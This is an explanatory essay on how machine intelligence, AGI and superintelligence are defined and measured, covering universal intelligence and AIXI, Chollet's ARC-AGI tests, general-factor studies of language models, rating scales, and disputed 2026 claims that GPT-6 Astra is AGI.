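Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky or malicious choice of reference machine can make almost any agent seem highly intelligent or highly unintelligent. In a simple version of their argument, one world gives no reward, ever, to an agent that begins by moving left, and gives the full reward of 1 to any other agent. A reference machine could describe this world in one bit and need ten extra bits for every other world. The other worlds together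 would then add less than 0.001 to any agent's total. An agent that began by moving left would score almost zero, however clever it was afterwards. An agent that moved right and then did nothing would score at least 0.5, very nearly the maximum. Leike and Hutter also show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that never does anything, some choice of machine brings its score as close as one likes to the highest possible.

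Researchers call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One researcher tried to identify the natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it can imitate some standard machine using a short translation program, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

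### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000, before the measure was defined. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which one it is in. Each hypothesis starts with the weight 2^(−*K*) and loses weight when it predicts badly. To choose an action, AIXI works through every possible future in every environment it might be in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

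This makes AIXI the best agent on average, but not in every environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" about each, and hands over the note if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent agent has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots the agent for saying it. A very unintelligent person who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was the better bet.

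Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces some result requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer could get closer and closer to the true value but could not tell in general how close it was. Even if *K* were known, working through all possible futures would be impossible in practice.

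AIXI's behavior also depends on its reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" version that starts out almost certain it will get zero reward forever if it ever departs from some fixed routine. While it follows the routine, it sees the same things whether or not this belief is true, so it never finds evidence against it. It will leave the routine only if it expects the routine to yield almost no reward. If the routine is to predict every third digit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, this AIXI will be right a third of the time, while someone tossing a coin would be right half the time. A small bias in the reference machine is enough to cause this. For an AIXI that accepts anything better than 1% of the maximum reward, the machine has to make programs for ordinary worlds only seven or eight bits longer.

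*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why a badly chosen machine does much more harm to a program that acts than to one that only predicts. A program that only predicts a sequence makes a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the right answer every time. An agent sees only the results of what it does, and never learns what rewards other actions would have brought. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more, for instance with Thompson sampling (mentioned in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025), in which it picks one plausible hypothesis at random and acts for a time as if it were true. However, Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to overcome any bias has to try things it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Exploration can correct an agent's bias, but it doesn't settle which machine should be used to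 compare agents.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AIXI as the end point of a continuum. Google DeepMind released the report in June 2026 and revised it in November, and Legg and Hutter are among its fourteen authors. The lowest of its three stages is AGI, a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI. The next is ASI, and the last is "Universal AI", meaning AIXI, a limit that ever stronger superintelligences could approach but never reach. Because universal intelligence varies continuously, Genewein and colleagues think AGI and ASI don't need an exact border between them.

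Their bar for ASI is higher than most. An ASI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so that they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

The top of this continuum is defined without reference to people, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the two lower stages are not. They also say they don't use the universal intelligence score literally. No one has calculated it for a language model or a person, so the claim that the score rises from AGI to ASI to AIXI is only a reasonable conjecture.

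### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

Universal intelligence does not depend on where an agent's skill comes from. Leike and Hutter point out that an enormous table listing what AIXI would do at each step, over enough steps, would score almost as well as AIXI, even though such a table would learn nothing.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all, because a developer with enough built-in knowledge or training data can give a program any level of skill at a known task. For example, a program could master any video game by storing a good move for each of a huge number of situations and looking up the situation most similar to the current one. Chess, like Mitchell's law exam, is a better test of people than of machines, because people aren't born knowing chess and must use more general abilities to learn to play it well.

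Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither could have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The definition has to specify the range of tasks, what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), how much experience it gets, and how far the test differs from what it has practiced. A system that reaches a good standard after ten games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if the second eventually plays better.

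### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet tried to put this into practice with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorizing old puzzles should not help. The puzzles assume only what psychologists believe people know from birth or soon after: that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry. They contain no words or cultural symbols.

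The first version lasted about five years. In a 2020 competition, the winning program scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written rules. The second version, from 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. People spend about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with thirty seconds in the first version.

Both versions proved easier to prepare for than Chollet had hoped. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. While working on a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions had mentioned neither the test nor the colors.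 *PotARCin* (2026) reports that models now solve nearly all of the first version, and asks whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

The third version replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the aim is, and then plan how to achieve it. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Random play must not win a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers tolerate some lucky wins on the first level.

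The testers score each level by dividing the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 moves, an AI that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. When the test came out in March 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best model scored 0.5%.

By comparison, the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. But a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it, and the human standard for each level comes only from the players who completed that level. An ordinary person who played every game might therefore score well below 100%.

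Counting moves is also an incomplete measure of efficiency. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that computation between moves isn't counted, so an AI that thinks for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that answers at once. The count leaves out everything a model learned in training, too, which Chollet's definition is supposed to take into account.

The foundation tries to limit this advantage by keeping most of the games secret, making them different from the public ones, and testing models without any special software. In one of its experiments, researchers wrote such software to help Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a few of the games. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one variant of a public game but stayed at 0% in another game, because the intelligence the researchers had put into the software did not carry over.

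*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more basic objection that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The games are more varied than the grids were, but they are still short, silent and self-contained. A system could learn them as efficiently as a person and still be slow to learn how to run a hospital ward.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

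Four researchers, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, would abandon the idea of general intelligence altogether. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that humans seem general only because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so people are good at chess only compared with other people.

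Chollet had made much the same point about human intelligence. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, probably because their ancestors had to find their way around. But when they are asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect the best systems to consist of specialists, because a system that spreads limited resources over many unrelated tasks will tend to do each of them less well. For example, they say that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

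When LeCun argued this in December 2025, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are mostly talking about different things, but the reply is the stronger argument. A cheap home computer with unlimited time and storage could also run any program, so this kind of generality does not distinguish a brain from a much less impressive machine.

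The new definition still depends on people, because human performance is the standard for the first group of tasks, and the second includes only tasks that are useful, presumably to people. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined and regard the choice as a separate matter, but without a definition nobody can say which tasks outside human ability a system has to learn. Speed of learning is also hard to compare. A model whose training included a task will seem to learn it instantly, so a tester would need Chollet's controls for prior knowledge.

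### Can a definition without humans be applied?

Chollet thinks a human frame of reference is "necessary", partly because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem. No method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so a method can be good only relative to some selection of problems. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same theorem to argue that universal intelligence is not feasible. This argument does not work against Legg and Hutter's definition, because they give simple environments more weight, and with that weighting some agents are better than others. Their scale can also be useful even though nothing can reach the top of it.

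The theorem does show that the result depends entirely on the weights, which someone has to choose. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal definition in which a system can be an AGI only in relation to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a way of scoring them, and a budget of time and computing power. Majumdar considers the claim "this system is an AGI" undefined, rather than false, when these are missing. Calling a system "human-level" does not specify them either.

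Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. Suppose the pass mark is success on 95% of tasks, and a system manages 95.5%. If 1% of the mix shifts from tasks it can do to tasks it can't, it falls to 94.5% and is no longer an AGI. This matters only near the pass mark, since a system that started at 99% would still pass after the same shift.

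Legg and Hutter answer the complaint that their definition is impractical by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to have a clean definition and keep improving the tests. The history of ARC-AGI supports them, since developers learned to prepare for the first two versions and the foundation had to write a third.

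But the comparison fails because the measure of intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine, while the randomness of an infinite sequence does not. A fixed number of extra bits makes no difference to randomness in the long run, but a single bit reversed the order of A and B. Before approximating universal intelligence with a test, a tester would have to decide which worlds count as simple, and the most natural reason to prefer one answer is that it gives more weight to worlds like ours.

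As a compromise, Genewein and colleagues consider counting only tasks of "current and future human interest". They warn that a strict limit of this kind would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, and suggest that a softer version could give such tasks more weight. Under either version, somebody would have to decide what people are interested in.

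## Is there one scale of intelligence on which machines can pass humans?

"Human level" and "far above human" both seem to assume a single scale of intelligence on which a machine could reach and then pass humans. This doesn't require an exact formula such as universal intelligence, but there has to be a fact about which of two minds is more intelligent and, for "far above", by how much.

### From the mouse to Einstein

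The familiar version of the scale runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee and the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky and Bostrom place the last two very close together, because human brains differ much less from each other than from a mouse's. In their view, a machine might take a long time to reach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein almost at once.

The philosopher David Chalmers used this picture to define three levels of machine intelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

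People can recognize AI+ by ranking minds, but to recognize AI++ they must also compare the machine's lead over the most intelligent human with that human's lead over a mouse. Suppose a test gives the mouse 1 point and the human 100. The gap is 99 points, so AI++ begins at 199. If the testers instead report the logarithm of the points, so that each extra unit means ten times as many points, the mouse scores 0, the human scores 2, and AI++ begins at 4, which is 10,000 points. A machine with 500 points is AI++ on the first scale but not on the second, although both scales put every mind in the same order.

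Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, so he asks for a measure that fits ordinary intuitions about intelligence. One option is to require a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, but this helps only if "100 times as intelligent" already means something. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that any measure people devised would be too human-centered to be accurate. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is a good reason to measure one thing instead of another, but it doesn't settle the size of the gaps between minds, because people can't tell by intuition whether Einstein is 99 points beyond a mouse or two units.

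### The case against a single line

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on the site The Technium. He argues that if intelligence were one quantity, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, squirrels, octopuses and blue whales, but there is no evidence of such a ranking. He says a squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns but is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and expects AIs to be different from people without being superior to them.

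Kelly also argues from trade-offs, much as Goldfeder and colleagues do in favor of specialists, and expects minds to follow the same pattern as physical machines. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

The trade-off is real, but it isn't enough to support Kelly's conclusion. It implies that a specialist will usually beat a generalist built with the same resources. But a person is also a generalist, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, while a machine can use a whole data center. It also doesn't matter much whether the machine is really one entity. A thousand specialist programs, with another program that passes each question to the right one, could look from the outside like a single mind that was good at everything.

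*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) criticizes the idea that each success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples are chess programs, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3. The comparison fits the chess program Deep Blue well, since nothing it did at chess helped it with anything else, but it fits later language models less well because one model now handles law, code and poetry.

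Susan Schneider accepts that these models are general, but thinks the line gives people the wrong idea of what to expect from them. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls them "savant systems", meaning AIs that combine extraordinary abilities with serious deficits. GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, but chatbots of its generation also made up facts and tended to agree with whatever the user already believed. Schneider's wider term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligences. (Some autistic people dislike the word "savant", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace to an old stereotype.)

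Superintelligence, if it arrives, may come without any humanlike machine before it. Many writers expect it to follow what Schneider calls "strict AGI", a machine that performs cognitive tasks just as a normal person does. But chatbots already do some things better than people, such as writing ten pages in seconds. A developer could turn a chatbot into a strict AGI only by making it worse at those things, and no company has a reason to do that. People who wait for a strict AGI as a warning could therefore miss the approach of something more powerful.

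This alone does not refute the idea of a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare progress in intelligence to climbing a mountain. Hikers can take different paths, but everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark. Similarly, a machine's strengths and weaknesses might balance out at human level for a time, even if it never resembled a person. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

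### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one mind's strengths against another's. If one formula gave a machine an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible one would give a very different number, just as GPT-5's AGI Score depends on which kind of average is used. It is arguably unprincipled because it favors whatever one species happens to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why humans should be the standard instead of apes. Humans have weaknesses too, since they read slowly, forget quickly and can hold only a few things in mind at once.

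They distinguish "familiar" from "strange" intelligence instead of ranking minds on a single scale. A familiar intelligence acts or works as people do. Familiarity comes in degrees, so a dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is the strangest intelligence people have met. It can combine superhuman insight with errors that hardly any human would make, even within one domain.

If that is right, a bizarre failure is weak evidence of how intelligent a system is overall. Some image-recognition programs will confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no person would notice, and critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, which might look equally ridiculous to a mind that did not, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. A single high score is also weak evidence,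 since an IQ test, like the law exam in Mitchell's example, may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

The argument covers only isolated failures. A program that mistakes one doctored strawberry for a dog has a blind spot, but one that misreads a third of ordinary photographs is bad at seeing. Testers therefore need to know how common the errors are and how many kinds of task they affect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single score is also conditional. They argue that it loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated, which researchers can check.

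### Do abilities rise and fall together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and researchers have since confirmed it in many populations. To measure how strong the pattern is, they find the one number per person that best reproduces all the test scores, then calculate what share of the differences between people it accounts for. Psychologists call this number *g*, for general intelligence. If every pair among ten tests had a correlation of 0.5, *g* would account for 55% of the differences. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a share of 40% to 60% for typical sets of human tests. Different sets of tests give almost the same *g*, and it predicts success at school and work.

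None of this shows that *g* is a thing in the brain. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, and scores would then be correlated because any two tests share some of them. Or abilities may help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics. On either account, *g* sums up a person's abilities without causing them, much as a price index sums up prices.

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did so for several hundred models. More recent studies include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*. All of them found one dominant factor:

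| Study | Models with the necessary scores | Benchmarks | Share of differences one number accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Zhu began with 421 entries, some of them the same model at different settings, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test is a good guide to its rank on a science test.

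Much of this agreement could come from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend cut that factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with anything from a 33-point drop to a 5-point rise. Krakauer's 90% fell to 77% after a similar correction.

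Model size probably also explains part of the correlation between test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) finds that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of scores seems mostly to reflect model size. Allowing for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. These corrections may go too far, because newer and larger models really are more capable, and subtracting the trend removes that progress as well. A substantial common factor remains even after the corrections.

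A single number still misses some differences between models. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the differences, and three factors raised this to 81%. This small improvement disappeared when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the second dimension "Claudiness", a tendency, common in Anthropic's Claude models, to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates models with a single number, but accepts that two models can rank differently in different domains.

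Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, one number accounted for 92% of the differences on four benchmarks. Among four later models that reason step by step, it accounted for only 64%, but four models are far too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, benchmarks tend to be *negatively* correlated, by −0.24 on average, and takes this as a sign of hidden specialization. But subtracting a shared average from five scores forces the remainders to add up to zero, so some must be negative if others are positive. With five benchmarks that count about equally, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The evidence for specialization is that particular pairs, such as hard mathematics and hard science, remain positively correlated.

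These studies also cover a limited range of systems. Nearly all are general-purpose language models, built with similar methods and overlapping data. A specialized system such as the chess computer Deep Blue would rank near the bottom of Epoch AI's index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, quotes Epoch AI's warning that narrower models may score low on the index "despite being very capable within their domain".

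More importantly, no people took the tests, and being able to rank each group on one scale does not mean that the same scale fits both. Imagine three models that score 20, 60 and 100 for mathematics and 5, 15 and 25 for memory. Three people score 20, 30 and 40 for mathematics and 40, 60 and 80 for memory. Within each group the two scores rise in exact proportion, so one number is enough to rank everyone. But the middle model is better than the middle person at mathematics (60 to 30) and worse at memory (15 to 60), and neither group's ranking shows which is more intelligent.

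### A mind that is better at everything

There is a way to rank minds without a common scale. If one is better than another at every task, it is ahead however anyone weighs the tasks. Take a person and two machines, with invented scores for mathematics and negotiation:

| | Mathematics | Negotiation | Equal weights | Negotiation counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 70 | 65 | 67 |
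| Machine X | 90 | 80 | 85 | 83 |
| Machine Y | 95 | 40 | 68 | 58 |

Machine X outranks the person under any positive weights for the two abilities. The comparison requires only an order within each ability, so X would still be ahead on both if the scores were squared or replaced by their logarithms.

Machine Y, a savant system, beats the person if mathematics and negotiation count equally and loses if negotiation counts double, so neither is more intelligent until someone chooses the weights. X and Y can't be ranked without weights either, because Y is the better mathematician. A world with a superintelligence could therefore still lack a single ranking of minds.

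This is the strongest reply to Kelly, whose own essay relies on it. Kelly predicts that no one entity will do everything better than people do, which requires knowing what that would mean. "Smarter than humans" in this sense is a meaningful description, even if nothing ever fits it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently, but that is a forecast about AI and doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions.

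The forecast could easily be right, because being better at *everything* is hard. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of beating the best human at each of 1,000 unrelated tasks. Its chance of winning all of them is about 1 in 23,000. Real tasks are related, which makes winning all of them much more likely. If there is a general factor, so that whatever improves a model at one task improves it at most others, its weak abilities will tend to improve along with its strong ones. But the weak abilities still have to pass the human level, and a weakness that all models share can persist even when their scores on different tasks are highly correlated.

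Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is less strict because it requires a machine to exceed humans in "virtually all domains", not every one. Allowing a few exceptions means that the overall comparison again depends on how abilities are weighted, though usually only slightly. If a machine is 30 points ahead of people on 99 abilities and 30 points behind on one, it is ahead overall unless that one ability gets more than half of the total weight. One ability might deserve that much weight for some purposes. An employer who needs someone to run a project for a year may care more about whether a candidate can remember what happened last week than about all its other abilities.

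A machine could cause an intelligence explosion without ranking above people on a single scale. Chalmers restates the argument for an explosion without the word "intelligence". His version needs one ability, perhaps programming, that lets a system with more of it build another with more still. It also needs a second ability that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, which improves when the first one does. Machine Y might start such a process if it were talented at programming instead of mathematics, even if it negotiated badly. Which other abilities improved would depend on which ones are correlated in systems of that type. Chalmers thinks such a link is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

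### How much smarter?

"Smarter at mathematics" is clear enough if people agree on what counts as mathematics, but "a thousand times smarter" also requires a scale that allows multiples. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that multiples make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as length or time. Some scales give only an order. Others, like degrees Celsius, also have equal steps, so the rise from 1° to 2° is the same as the rise from 2° to 3°, but 2° is not twice as hot as 1° because 0°C is an arbitrary point.

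Most measures of ability do little more than rank people or machines. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but is not 50% better. An IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than average, because psychologists set the average at 100 by convention. GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed the scale.

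Games come closest to showing exactly how many times better one player is than another. One standard method rates players so that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. This gives "a thousand times stronger" a definite meaning, but only about winning. The best chess programs never lose to people, partly because they don't make the clear mistakes that even champions sometimes make. By this method they would be infinitely stronger, yet few players would call them infinitely better at chess. The problem is worse outside games. A model that beats another on 99.9% of coding problems has odds of about a thousand to one in its favor, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at writing software.

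"A thousand times faster" has a clear meaning because time has a true zero, and "a thousand times as many copies" is equally clear. Speed and collective superintelligence can therefore be measured in multiples, at least in terms of their inputs. Quality superintelligence has no comparable unit, so although a machine "as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse" would be far ahead, nobody knows how to measure either gap.

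## Has AGI arrived, and what depends on the answer?

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

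Brockman and Huang had both been more specific elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman guessed that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Huang had already said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March that AGI was here. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had suggested an unusual test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang's September post did not mention this test.

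OpenAI's leaders gave three different answers within ten days on whether the company had reached AGI, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite there, but would have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it had come 80% of the way. Brockman said the AGI era had begun. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

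Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That doesn't make his claim false, but because Huang named no test, others can judge it only by choosing their own definition and looking at what Astra can do.

### What Astra can do

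The ARC Prize Foundation ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests in this table, and the other scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement:

| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's setup | the same games, with the model's reasoning kept between requests | no score | 99.9% |
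| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because of the software around the model, called a harness. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With it, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, far more than at the highest setting in the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in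 the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is the better way to compare models. But the people who set the human standard kept their memories between moves, and a person playing each move from written notes alone would presumably do worse too. OpenAI's harness also contains nothing written specially for these games, unlike the software that helped Claude Opus 4.6 with one game and not another. The higher score is therefore reasonable evidence about the system that customers can use. ARC Prize still thinks a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

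With OpenAI's harness, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The median leaves out players who failed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves for longer.

Even so, ARC Prize states that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned when it launched the test that a full score would not prove AGI. The games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite goal. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that they measure one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He doubts there will ever be a single test for something general.

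In mathematics, Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best figure was 240, and before that 246 had stood for more than a decade. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several did, because only Astra's own work can support the claim that Astra is AGI.

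The results on office work are much weaker. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than twice its predecessor's score, but still failed most of the test. Benchmark designers deliberately choose difficult tasks, so the score does not measure the share of people's jobs that Astra can do. Astra also did no better overall than some older models. On an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 61.2, while Sol scored 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If the index is a fair guide, there is no obvious reason to date AGI to Astra rather than to Fable 5.1.

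### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI arrived well before Astra. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of it. They admitted that these models invented court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic. But they compared them to ENIAC, built in 1945, which people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

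Agüera y Arcas claims that mastering language opens the way to almost everything else. This isn't true of people, because patients who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. He told Musser that language models are different because they don't cleanly separate language from reasoning. On this argument, generality depends on what people can usefully ask a machine to attempt, so even a poor language model is more general than the best chess program. But the argument has little to do with how well a machine performs, which is what most definitions based on human ability are about.

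In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) went further in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and called the evidence "clear". They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They think the answer is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and stop favoring their own species (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They begin with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to ask whether a machine can pass for a human in a written conversation, and argue that Turing would accept today's systems as intelligent.

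The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. Every healthy adult has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, including people who would fail a bar exam and cannot write code. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a machine could have general intelligence in the ordinary sense without doing that. Someone can therefore accept what Chen and colleagues say about intelligence and still deny that AGI, in the charter's sense, has arrived.

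### What skeptics think is missing

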